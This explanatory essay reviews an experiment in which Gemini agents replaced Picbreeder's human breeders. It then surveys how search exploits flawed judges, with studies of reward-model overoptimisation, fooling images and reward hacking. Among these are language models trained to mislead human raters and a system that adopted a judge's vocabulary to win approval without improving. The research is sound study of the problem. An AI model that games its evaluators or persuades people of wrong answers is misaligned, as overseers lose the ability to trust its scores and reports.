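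Krol and McCormack may also have asked their artist the wrong question. The artist chose the better drawing of each pair, whereas a person breeding drawings may choose one that isn't very good because it suggests something new. When Stanley picked the alien face that became a car, he was choosing something to breed from. Machado and colleagues add that users can tire of one kind of picture and begin to value novelty above beauty. A judge could therefore match a person's choices at the start of a session but not an hour later.

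Researchers could detect some of these problems by repeating the test during a search. They could take high-ranking candidates from early, middle and late generations, ask the person to compare them, and record how often and in which direction the judge errs. This would take a few hundred comparisons, fewer than the artist made for the original ranking. To learn whether the judge also keeps good stepping stones, they would need to have people and models each run whole searches under the same rules, then compare the results.

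## What happened when vision-language models replaced Picbreeder's users

Earle and colleagues compared the pictures that AI agents bred on their rebuilt Picbreeder with the archive made by the original site's users, and preferred the human archive. The agents bred recognisable things, including cars, foxes and a skull, but published some of them dozens of times with only small changes. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the models, because the agents worked under instructions and limits that Picbreeder's users never had.

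### Two archives

Each run lasted 2,000 sessions of 20 generations, and each session ended with one published picture. Every new batch of 15 pictures included exact copies of the parents, so an agent could keep a picture unchanged from one generation to the next. The researchers ran each setting six times with different random seeds. In the main experiments, the agents were copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By default, they had no personality descriptions, made no random choices, and could see only the current batch and the previous round of the session.

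The human archive contains 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry, from the site's early days until it closed around 2016. The files are in order of publication, so the human archive can be compared with the agents' at the same size. Repeated runs show how much the agents' results vary by chance, but there is only one human archive, so nobody knows how different the pictures would have been if Picbreeder had started again with other users.

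Earle and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two lines of descent that both end in a car. The human line goes from a face to an eye, a frog and then the car. The agents' line goes from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and finally a car. The project's web page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), lists the agents' titles for the nine pictures in their line. Six of the titles include the word "chrome", and the last three are "Chrome Roadster", "Chrome Speedster" and "Chrome Streamliner". The researchers think people take larger steps between publications and end up with sharper pictures. They picked these two lines because the endings were alike, so the pair illustrates their claim but doesn't test it.

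### Scoring an archive

The researchers tried to capture the difference with four measures, three of which rely on models.

Semantic recall measures how well an archive depicts the 1,824 objects named in THINGS, a research collection. It uses SigLIP 2, which, like CLIP, places pictures and phrases in the same space. For each name, the program finds the closest picture in the archive, and the score combines these best matches. The paper describes the score as a distance, which would make lower scores better, but treats higher scores as better. The values are all close to 0.09 and look like average similarities. If they were distances, even random blobs would match most of the names almost perfectly.

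Visual coverage measures how widely the pictures are spread. The program turns each picture into a vector and picks 100 representatives, starting with a random picture and repeatedly adding the one furthest from all those already picked. The score is the distance from the most isolated remaining picture to its nearest representative:

r = max over pictures x of (min over representatives c of d(x, c)).

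Semantic coverage applies the same formula to captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes one sentence about each picture, and another model turns the sentences into vectors.

Tree balance measures how evenly descendants are spread across the branches of the archive's family tree. It is low when most pictures descend from a few favourites.

The table gives the average over six runs, with the standard error.

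| Who chose | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default agents | 0.087 ± 0.001 | 0.614 ± 0.002 | 0.696 ± 0.004 | 0.235 ± 0.026 |
| Agents with 25% random choices | 0.088 ± 0.001 | 0.638 ± 0.009 | 0.717 ± 0.004 | 0.249 ± 0.022 |
| Agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 ± 0.001 | 0.665 ± 0.004 | 0.734 ± 0.013 | 0.476 ± 0.013 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.080 ± 0.001 | 0.612 ± 0.005 | 0.692 ± 0.002 | 0.540 ± 0.003 |
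| Humans (one archive) | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

The default agents did no better than random choice on either coverage measure. But random choice reached 90% of the human score for visual coverage and 95% for semantic coverage, although most random pictures don't look like anything. So a high coverage score is weak evidence that people would enjoy the archive.

This follows from the formula. Each representative was at least r from all the earlier ones when the program picked it, and the most isolated leftover picture is at least r from all 100. A score of r therefore means that the archive contains 101 pictures all at least r apart, but the other 1,899 could be copies of one fox picture without changing the score.

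Semantic recall separates the agents from random choice, but scores across all settings tried range only from 0.079 to 0.089. Agents with 100 personalities scored 0.089, the same as humans, yet Earle and colleagues thought the human archive was plainly better. They may have seen something that recall misses, or they may have been biased, since they knew which archive was which. No independent judges compared the archives without knowing their source. Earle and colleagues suggest studies with human judges as a next step.

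Tree balance also needs careful interpretation, because a higher score isn't always better. Random choice scores highest because it branches evenly from good and bad pictures. The human archive scores between the default agents, which kept returning to their favourites, and the agents with 1,000 personalities, which branched more evenly than people did.

### Random choices and favourite parents

People choose partly on a whim, so the researchers tested whether some randomness would help. In each round of selection, the program had a set probability of skipping the model and taking a random action. It usually picked a random parent, but sometimes changed the colour setting or the mutation strength.

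When 25% of choices were random, both coverage scores rose and recall stayed about the same. The archives contained fewer repeated foxes and fishbones, but the pictures were less sharp. Recall fell once half or more of the choices were random. With 100% random choices, the agents could still decide which archived picture to branch from and how to rate the results. Recall was then 0.082, barely above the 0.080 for an archive made without a model, although the researchers noticed a few recognisable forms. In that setting, the 20 generations between branching and publishing act like one very large mutation.

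Randomness did little to stop the agents from branching repeatedly from the same pictures. At 25% randomness, tree balance rose from 0.235 to 0.249, an increase smaller than the standard error. Earle and colleagues find it interesting that the favouritism persists despite so much randomness, and they describe the model as always having a clear favourite. But the random actions applied only to selection within a session, not to the choice of which picture to branch from, so there was little reason to expect them to change that choice directly. A better test would randomise some branching decisions and leave the breeding to the model.

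The site's layout may also have strengthened the favouritism. Of the 100 pictures an agent saw before branching, 20 were the top-rated and 20 were the most branched, so agents kept seeing pictures that were already popular. Picbreeder's human users could also search and browse beyond such lists, but the agents could not.

### Soda cans

An agent's memory was the number of earlier rounds in the session that it could see. The researchers expected more memory to help agents notice when they were stuck, but feared that very long inputs would confuse them.

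| Earlier rounds visible | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| 1 (default) | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| All, plus a request for novelty | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 |

Agents with no memory often published duplicates. Seeing one earlier round helped a great deal, but seeing two or ten made the results worse again. The archives with ten rounds of memory had the lowest recall, slightly below random choice, although that difference is well within the margin of error.

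Those archives also contained some of the most polished pictures in the experiment. In several runs, the agents bred near-photorealistic pictures of soda can tops and published them repeatedly. Can tops were almost absent from runs with other amounts of memory. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* shows the top-rated list from one run, with titles such as "Aluminum Can Top", "Pop Top" and "Photorealistic Can Top". Every picture on the list is a can top with the maximum average rating of 5.00.

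The many polished pictures of cans barely raised recall, because recall counts only the best picture for each name. The researchers also averaged how closely each picture resembles its nearest name. By contrast, agents with no memory scored best on this measure because they kept refining one form.

Earle and colleagues suspect that when an agent can read its earlier choices and reasons, it starts to agree with them and pursues the same goal more and more firmly. That could explain why a single session evolves toward a can, but not why the next session does too, since a new copy of the model runs it with no memory of the last one. The shared archive probably explains the repetition. New copies of the model gave the cans top ratings, the cans filled the top-rated list, and the next agents chose from that list.

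Coverage recovered when agents could see the whole session, but these agents also received different instructions. The researchers asked them to identify the most similar picture in the archive, explain how their own differed from it, and avoid publishing anything "redundant or boring". The recovery may be due to these instructions rather than the extra memory. The full-memory agents were also the only ones that could still see the archive sample when they chose what to publish.

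This last point also affects how to interpret the default agents' repetitions. The agents saw 100 archived pictures at the start of a session, but the sample dropped out of view after two rounds. When an agent later published a fox, it could not check whether the archive already had twenty foxes. A person who had looked at Picbreeder's front page would probably have remembered a row of foxes. A fairer test of the model's preference for novelty would keep the sample in view at all memory lengths, with and without the request to publish something new. The researchers list keeping it in view as a possible improvement.

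### A thousand personalities

Picbreeder's users had different tastes. One prolific user kept to plain shapes and straight lines, while others liked insects or faces. The researchers imitated this variety with one-line personality descriptions. Some describe a manner, such as acting like "a skeptical critic who thinks everything is 'derivative'". Others describe a preference, such as liking images that evoke the smell of campfire smoke. Each session began with a personality drawn at random from that run's pool.

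Using a pool of ten personalities did not help. Each was used in about 200 of the 2,000 sessions, and its earlier pictures were nearly always among the 100 shown, so the agent could continue from them. One personality, described as searching for the dry red of terracotta clay, filled part of the archive with almost identical squares of that colour.

With a pool of 1,000 personalities, each came up about twice, and its earlier pictures were unlikely to be among those displayed. The agent therefore had to start from a picture that suited a different personality. Earle and colleagues hope that this mismatch can produce something like the leaps in the human archive, where one user turned another's alien face into a car.

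In this setting, the models reached a semantic coverage of 0.734, compared with 0.730 for humans. The difference is less than a third of the standard error, so the two are effectively tied. Humans were ahead by 0.016, or four standard errors, on visual coverage, which does not depend on captions.

The pictures make the tie look even less impressive. Between 10% and 20% of the archive consisted of fine-grained, mostly grey patterns that the researchers could not interpret and that rarely appeared in other settings. They compare these patterns to adversarial images, which cause a model to confidently give an answer that no person would.

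Such patterns could account for the whole score. In an archive of 2,000 pictures, they amount to 200 to 400, and the coverage formula needs only 101 that are far apart, 100 as representatives and one as the isolated leftover. A single odd picture would matter much less, because it would become one of the representatives. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) proves a related result, that the set with the best coverage must always include an extreme outlier.

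For that to happen, their captions would have to differ widely, which is likely if the model invents what it describes. A person might call fifty of these patterns "grey static", but a model asked for a sentence about each might describe a galaxy in one, fur in another and a city at night in a third. Models do describe things that aren't there. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) replaced photographs with black rectangles and found that the model often made up their contents. *Mirage Probes* (2026) cites earlier work in which vision-language models confidently answered questions about images they had never received.

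Neither of those studies used these patterns or this captioning model, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Earle and colleagues propose captioning the same picture several times and measuring how much the captions vary. If they vary a lot, the variety comes from the captioning. Earle and colleagues also suggest that successive agents may have shaped some patterns to suit several personalities at once. Another useful check would be to remove the patterns from the archive and recalculate the coverage.

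Some agents may have been following their instructions. The printed sample of 40 personalities includes one drawn to "bad analog TV reception", one that likes tape tracking errors and one that likes video feedback loops, so a screen of static counts as a success for them. The researchers had asked for personalities without explicit goals, but ten of the 40 begin with "You are searching for", followed by a target such as the yellow of a lemon rind or a shape that resembles a kite.

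Other ways of measuring variety might also rank the archives differently. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures that, like these, work on vectors. It separates diversity into the number of categories, how evenly items are spread over them, and how different the categories are. The most widely used measure, the average distance between pairs, did worse than several alternatives on all three. The tests used text and simulated data, and they didn't include the formula used for the Picbreeder archives. But that formula is barely affected by evenness, so its scores hardly reflect how uneven an archive full of foxes is.

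### What the agents had been told to do

Earle and colleagues write that they replaced people with agents "without explicit objectives". Several of them worked at Sakana AI, a Tokyo company whose announcement, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), describes the set-up as having no target image and no explicit definition of progress.

The instructions, which the paper prints in full, gave the agent an explicit goal: "Your goal is to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects." There was no target image, and the agent could choose the object. Picbreeder's users, by contrast, could breed whatever they liked, and some preferred abstract shapes.

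The agents' goal makes their results harder to compare with people's in two ways. Semantic recall measures resemblance to common objects, which the agents were trying to produce and the people were not, so the near-tie on recall is less impressive. The goal also offers a simpler explanation for the soda cans than a lack of creativity. A photorealistic can is an excellent answer to a request for a familiar object, and the standard instructions did not ask for a new one, so an agent that bred yet another can may have just been following instructions.

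The instructions also told agents to work in greyscale about 78% of the time and to make colour pictures 64% of the final archive. An agent that sees only its own session can't manage the share of colour in an archive of 2,000 pictures. With little memory, the agents often left the archive almost entirely without colour.

Unlike the human users, the agents also had to run every session for 20 generations. Most people stopped well before that, with a median of 11 generations, but some went on for far longer. The human average was 21.96, close to the agents' 20, only because a few very long sessions, one of 765 generations, raised it.

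Before the researchers imposed this rule, agents published every slight variation on a picture they already liked, even when warned against it and even when they could see the whole session. The researchers restricted the agents because of this behaviour, and the restriction then hid part of it. The rule also made the settings easier to compare, because archives of the same size had taken the same number of generations. Earle and colleagues think that giving agents back the freedom the rule removed is probably important, and that the fixed sessions may be limiting the system.

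### Each model's own fixation

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recall of the models tested, though it was not the newest. After 500 sessions, it clearly beat a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, which kept breeding mushroom-like shapes. Two smaller Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, tended towards fine-grained noise. Two open models from the Qwen3-VL family, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, produced almost nothing but this noise. Assigning the Google models to agents at random also gave lower recall than using Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

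All the models worked on the same rebuilt site, yet one kept returning to mushrooms and others to static, so the particular fixation probably depends on the model. The size of the gap between agents and people, however, depends heavily on the set-up. Adding one line about personality to the instructions, without changing the model, raised visual coverage from 0.614 to 0.665 and closed about three quarters of the gap to the human score.

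Gemini 3 Pro may have been more thorough in following its instructions, which were to produce a convincing familiar object. The researchers describe its fixations as perfectionist. An instruction to follow whatever seemed interesting might have reversed the order of the two models, so the result does not show that better models make worse selectors.

### A skull that stays a skull

One run produced a skull, which let the researchers repeat Kumar and colleagues' analysis of the human-bred Skull. They added values between −1 and 1 to each of the network's weights in turn to see how the picture changed. The changes were fairly smooth, and most of the results still looked like skulls, whereas similar changes had badly distorted the skull in the copy trained by gradient descent. In the human-bred network, changing certain single weights opened the mouth or closed an eye, but no single weight in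 the new network had such an effect.

Earle and colleagues call this promising because it suggests a search run by models can produce fairly well-organised networks. They also name two problems with the comparison. The agents' skull, like the human-bred one, came from NEAT, not gradient descent. It was also a different and cruder picture. Earle and colleagues showed the weights that changed the agents' picture most, whereas Kumar and colleagues picked examples that showed each network at its best.

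Later work suggests that how a network grows is part of the explanation. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset its other weights and trained them by gradient descent. The trained network was partly well organised, with many left-right symmetric features. But wiring does not explain everything. Networks that Lehman and Stanley trained by gradient descent with the evolved wiring still forgot more during later training than the original Picbreeder networks did.

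To credit the agents' choices, the researchers would need a control that also used NEAT but chose at random. If networks from that run changed just as smoothly, NEAT would explain the result rather than the agents' choices. They would also need more than one skull. This one came from runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which mostly filled its archives with abstract patterns, so an otherwise poor archive can apparently produce a network that changes smoothly.

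*Are UFOs Real?* questions whether such networks require an open-ended search. It describes a method in which one network learns to reproduce a picture while a second tries to compress the first one's internal patterns, and the first is rewarded for being easy to compress. Trained this way on the Picbreeder butterfly, a network developed visibly more regular internal patterns than it did with ordinary training. If the method works more widely, there will be less reason to run searches like Picbreeder to get tidy networks, but finding new and interesting pictures will still be a good reason to run them.

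### The price of another try

A run with full memory that produces about 10,000 pictures, roughly as many as the human archive, costs around $10,000 in fees to Google. This works out to about a dollar per published picture, or five cents per round of choosing. Earle and colleagues had spent about $150,000 by the time they wrote the paper. Partly because of the cost, they used short memories by default and stopped most runs at 2,000 pictures. They think most settings deserve longer runs, and they did not test combinations, such as 1,000 personalities with some random choices.

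No rerun with newer models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In the closest later experiment, Miyazaki and colleagues had a vision-language model choose between virtual creatures to match a one-word target, and compared the results with random selection. The model's choices pushed the creatures in a consistent direction, towards forms that the same model judged to be better matches for the word. But each run had a fixed target and a single population, with no archive to branch from, so the experiment can't show whether a newer model would explore more productively than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

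Earle and colleagues have released their code, which includes an option to let agents choose when to end their sessions. At the same price per picture, six runs of 2,000 sessions with full memory would cost about $12,000. Someone could use those runs to test whether agents still breed pictures of soda cans when invited to follow whatever looks interesting instead of being asked for familiar objects.

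## How search exploits a judge's errors

The unreadable grey patterns in Earle and colleagues' archives may have survived because the models misjudged them. A search can exploit mistakes in any selector, including a fitness function. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) describes an automated search for programs that schedule transactions. The scoring code did not check that a schedule covered the whole workload, so a program could pass after scheduling only part of it. The harm from such mistakes depends partly on their size and on how many candidates the search tries.

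### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose that a judge's score is the candidate's real value plus an error:

score = value + error.

Suppose a judge's score is a candidate's value plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 15 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score in a batch of 15 averages about 2.45. Value and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that on average. The winner's expected value is therefore 1.23, and the judge overrates it by an average of 1.23. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's expected score is 4.58 and its expected value is 2.29.

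A larger search therefore still finds better candidates, but the judge overrates them more. A perfect judge would have found a value of 1.74 among 15 candidates and 3.24 among 1,000, so the errors cost 29% of the possible gain in both cases. If the standard deviations are σ_v for value and σ_e for error, a candidate with score s has an expected value of

s × σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²),

as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If errors vary twice as much as value does, only a fifth of the winner's score is real. An error that adds the same amount to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same.

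In this model, the share of the possible gain that a judge captures equals the correlation between score and value, here 0.71. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured both quantities for GPT-5, which scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but much of that came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were bad. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and picking the top-scored answer captured 21% of the possible gain. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, which left two thirds of pairs tied. When it compared two answers directly instead, the captured gain on a matched set of pairs rose from 21% to 61%, although the benefit was less consistent when it chose among four.

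### Rare but very large errors

Now suppose the judge scores almost every candidate correctly, but adds a huge bonus of unpredictable size to one in 1,000. If the batch contains such a candidate, the judge picks it. The expected value of that pick is 0, because the bonus is unrelated to value. The table compares this judge with the one that makes normally distributed errors.

| Candidates | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's value, normal errors | Winner's value, rare huge errors |
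|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.45 | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The judge with rare errors is better for small batches but useless for very large ones. Its top score keeps rising as the batches grow, so the scores alone don't show that the value of its picks has collapsed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that raising the score needed for acceptance can eventually bring the expected value of accepted candidates back to that of an unselected candidate. This happens when the judge's error is heavy-tailed and independent of value, and value has a sufficiently lighter tail. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx), so very large errors are not especially rare. If the independent error is sufficiently light-tailed,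 the expected value keeps rising for as long as better candidates exist.

Kwa and his co-authors also looked at which kind of error real judges make. They collected the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and most of the results looked light-tailed. Random texts seldom include extreme cases, so they also searched directly for high-scoring texts, and found only modest scores. These results are reassuring for those two models, but the favourable theorem requires errors that are independent of value, and they doubt that this holds in practice.

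### One large batch or many small ones

In evolutionary search, offspring inherit the features that the judge misjudges, so its errors can accumulate over generations. Suppose that a child has its parent's value and error, each changed by an independent normal amount with a standard deviation of 1, and that the program always breeds from the top scorer of 15 children. Each generation then adds an average of 1.23 to both the value and the error. After 20 generations and 300 candidates, the judge overrates the winner by about 25, compared with 2 if it had picked the best of 300 unrelated candidates.

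The value has also risen by 25, so repeated search is still well worthwhile here despite the inflated score. It becomes harmful once real improvements are hard to find but errors are still easy to find. Suppose that most mutations now damage a good picture, so that a child's value is on average 0.5 lower than its parent's, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while errors vary as before. The top-scoring picture's score still rises by 1.44 per generation, but its value falls by 0.11. Each batch contains better pictures, and a perfect judge would have gained 0.37 per generation by choosing them. Unlike a single draw, a repeated search can keep raising the score while lowering the value indefinitely.

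### Fooling images and prize-winning art

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran such a search against image classifiers, which return a confidence score for each category. They used MAP-Elites with one niche per category and the classifier's confidence in that category as the performance measure. They hoped for recognisable pictures, since Picbreeder's users had bred many of them from CPPNs.

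The searches mostly produced pictures that no one could recognise. After only a few generations, a network that reads handwritten digits was 99.99% confident in patterns that looked nothing like digits. A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories took longer to fool. After 5,000 generations, its median confidence in the best CPPN picture for each category was 88%, about the same as for real photographs. When the search mutated each pixel separately instead of using CPPNs, the median reached only 22% after 20,000 generations. Whether the search found the judge's errors therefore also depended on how it drew the pictures.

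Nguyen and his co-authors think this happens because a classifier only has to tell categories apart. A picture can score highly with a few features that distinguish its category, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball, without looking like the whole object.

They then put the fooling pictures in a category of their own, trained a new network and ran the search again. Fifteen rounds did nothing to protect the digit network. For the photograph network, one round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%, but the new network had partly learned to spot CPPN pictures in general. It assigned 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures to the new category, so as a selector on Picbreeder it would have rejected most of the good pictures.

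The same three researchers used a very similar method, which they called an Innovation Engine, to make art. It combines a search that collects varied results with a network that judges them. Lehman, Risi and Clune report in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* that its pictures got into a competitive university art show and won an award. They extended the method to solid objects, which a program photographed from six angles. An object scored well only if the network was confident in all six views, which rules out tricks that work from only one viewpoint.

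Lehman and colleagues also had 23 people rank sets of three pictures by how well they matched a category. Each set showed an object the network had confidently placed in the category, one it was less sure of, and one from a different category. People mostly ranked the pictures in the same order as the network. However, a picture can be the best of three without being recognisable on its own, and the researchers took the sets from categories where the search had succeeded.

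The network judging the art was no more accurate than the one that was fooled, but people applied a different standard to the results. An orange shape on a blue background fails as a photograph of a starfish, but it can pass as a stylised starfish once the viewer has read the title. The researchers also made the final selection of pictures to submit. A judge that is unreliable for finding accurate pictures can therefore still be adequate for finding striking ones.

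CLIP has a similar weakness. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for single images that CLIP would match to the titles of ten famous artworks at once. The artworks had similarity scores of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. An image found by evolutionary search, which used only CLIP's scores and not its weights, scored 0.32 to 0.38 with all ten titles. The search took 18,000 iterations of about 31 candidates, or some 560,000 images. At the speed Krol and McCormack measured for CLIP-IQA, scoring that many would take about an hour and a half.

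Images produced by stronger methods scored around 0.5. Unmanipulated images almost never score that high, so a program could flag such scores. This check would have missed the evolved image, whose scores mostly stayed within the normal range. *FoCLIP* (2025) proposes removing an image's colour and scoring it again. The scores of manipulated images fell by 63% on average, compared with 8.5% for originals, and the resulting test was up to 91% accurate. It would be little help on an archive that is already mostly grey.

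### Over-optimisation curves

Researchers who train language models have measured how real quality changes as they raise a judge's score. The judge is often a reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Asking people about every new answer was too expensive for Gao and colleagues, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised answers to score highly on a small model and checked them with the large one.

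They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the judge picks one. In reinforcement learning, the program repeatedly adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, which resembles evolution in that each step starts from the result of the last. Gao and colleagues measured the distance covered as d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.33 for 15 answers and 2.43 for 1,000. The true score followed

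R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the judge's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

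Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting point than best-of-n, but it peaked at a higher true score. It can easily continue past that peak, lowering the true score.

Stopping at the peak would help, but it requires an independent measure of quality, because the judge's own score is still rising at that point. Gao and colleagues tried a penalty for moving away from the original model, and found that it worked like stopping early and did not raise the peak.

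Larger judges and judges trained on more comparisons allowed higher true scores, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Gao and colleagues also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, retraining the judge on fresh data k times during the search adds βd ln k to the final score, so going from one round to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. They did not test this, and changing the judge every round also changes what the search selects for.

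These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits newer methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to the picture. They prove that the gain in value can't exceed

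σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of value, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons the judge has learned from and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more search can't raise the ceiling. Since K is roughly ln n for best-of-n, the number of candidates should grow about in proportion to the number of comparisons.

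In their experiments, a model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and smaller judges learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. The best achievable true score rose almost exactly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, even when about a third of the choices were wrong. A curve in ln M fitted nearly as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but both rise very slowly. With √(ln M), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that score by only 41%. An artist who wants a judge that can withstand a long search can't get one just by labelling more pictures.

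### Exploiting the judges of 2025 and 2026

Newer judges show the same pattern. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator against several judges, one at a time and in combination. Training against each judge raised the score it gave but often lowered measures of other qualities. A judge of human preference led to oversaturated colours. Every judge led to distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs, and combining two judges only partly helped.

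These judges shared a weakness in detecting distortions. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one intact picture and one that was obviously distorted. The preference judge scored the intact picture higher in 53% of pairs, little better than chance. The researchers then used about 200 example pictures to refine the instructions for a vision-language model, which got 80% right. Adding this model to the preference judge during training raised the generator's realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, though its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Once someone has noticed a specific fault, adding a judge that looks for it can evidently help more than adding another judge of general quality.

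In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a held-out measure of picture quality rose with the judge's score at first, then stalled or fell. The generator started adding people nobody had asked for and drifted towards an anime style. The dark, dense drawings that Krol and McCormack's artist kept getting may be a mild case of the same problem. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports the same problem in a robot-assembly experiment, where a vision-language model's rewards rose throughout training although the robot never completed the task.

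Rewriting the judge's instructions helps up to a point. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) describes a search for pictures that would make a vision-language model answer yes to a question, such as whether a clock showed 4:45. The search found loopholes. Longer instructions worked when they had only a few loopholes to rule out, but became unreliable with four or more. Querying the model several times for each picture was more robust but took more computation.

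Search can exploit a judge of text just as easily. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a defect-finding system whose developers used automatic search to improve its instructions. One change led the system to adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not make the system identify defects more precisely.

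*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the gap between a judge's approval rate and the accuracy of the answers it judged, using school mathematics. Small Qwen3 models answered questions, judged their own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on the verdicts. The approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% of the answers were correct. Zhou had the models answer without showing their reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers to approve. When the models reasoned step by step, about 84% of their answers were correct and the gap was only 9 percentage points.

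Zhou also required three judges from different model families to all accept an answer. Training against the original judge still raised the share of wrong answers they all accepted from 44% to 65%. Training against all three raised it to 73%, and a fourth judge, not used in training, also accepted wrong answers more often.

Averaging several judges helps much less when their errors are correlated. In the score-and-error calculation, averaging four judges with independent errors would raise the expected value of the top-scoring of 1,000 candidates from 2.29 to 2.90. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would rise only to 2.38, and adding more judges would hardly help. Nguyen and his co-authors had run into the same problem a decade earlier. When they averaged three different photo-classification networks, their search still found pictures that received at least 90% average confidence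 for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

Zhou's successful remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the submitted one. The judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to recalculate. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem itself, and on programming tasks the smallest model did worse with it. The method also has no obvious equivalent for pictures, since a judge can't work out the correct picture in advance.

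### Whether people are safer judges

Animals make similar mistakes when they choose mates. In an experiment published in 1982, Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of male long-tailed widowbirds, making them far longer than normal. These males attracted more nesting females than males with ordinary tails. In Western Australia, male jewel beetles try to mate with brown beer bottles, which have the colour and shine of a female but are much larger. Biologists call such things supernormal stimuli, because they exaggerate a cue and provoke a stronger response than the real thing. A preference for such cues works well enough on what the animal normally meets but goes wrong on objects outside that range, as a model's preference can.

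People, like model judges, can be misled when a search optimises for their approval. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether training on a learned measure of human approval teaches language models to persuade people of wrong answers. Models trained for comparison on a reward for being correct became more accurate, but people's approval of their answers rose only slightly or even fell. With the models trained for approval, both approval and the number of wrong answers that people accepted rose much more.

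When people breed pictures for themselves, a picture's value is how much they like it, so there is little room for error beyond a first impression that doesn't last. A model standing in for them can be wrong about what they like. Interactive evolution was probably safe from exploitation largely because users were judging by their own taste. People lose that advantage when they have to judge something they can't see directly, such as whether a program works.

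### Did fatigue protect interactive evolution?

Another possible explanation is that people got tired before a search could find their blind spots. A user who looks at 15 pictures in each of 20 generations sees 300. If one picture in 1,000 exploits a blind spot, that user has a 26% chance of seeing at least one. A default run of Earle and colleagues' agents went through about 600,000 pictures, which would include about 600 such pictures at the same rate.

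Fatigue can't protect against common errors, however. The digit network was fooled after only a few generations. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and pick the one it judged best. The model approved about 88% of the chosen programs, compared with 47% of programs taken at random, but only 29% of the chosen programs passed the tests, compared with 27% of the random ones. Sixteen candidates is about as many as Picbreeder shows on one screen. The photograph network took thousands of generations to fool in most categories, though, so a limit of 20 generations would probably have prevented much of the damage.

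Long searches by people support the same conclusion. DarwinTunes and Picbreeder both ran far beyond 20 generations without ending in things that people found worthless. However, no single person made enough choices to push the search very far toward a personal quirk. The listeners who later rated DarwinTunes' loops were also similar to those who had selected them, so the ratings would not have revealed a weakness they all shared.

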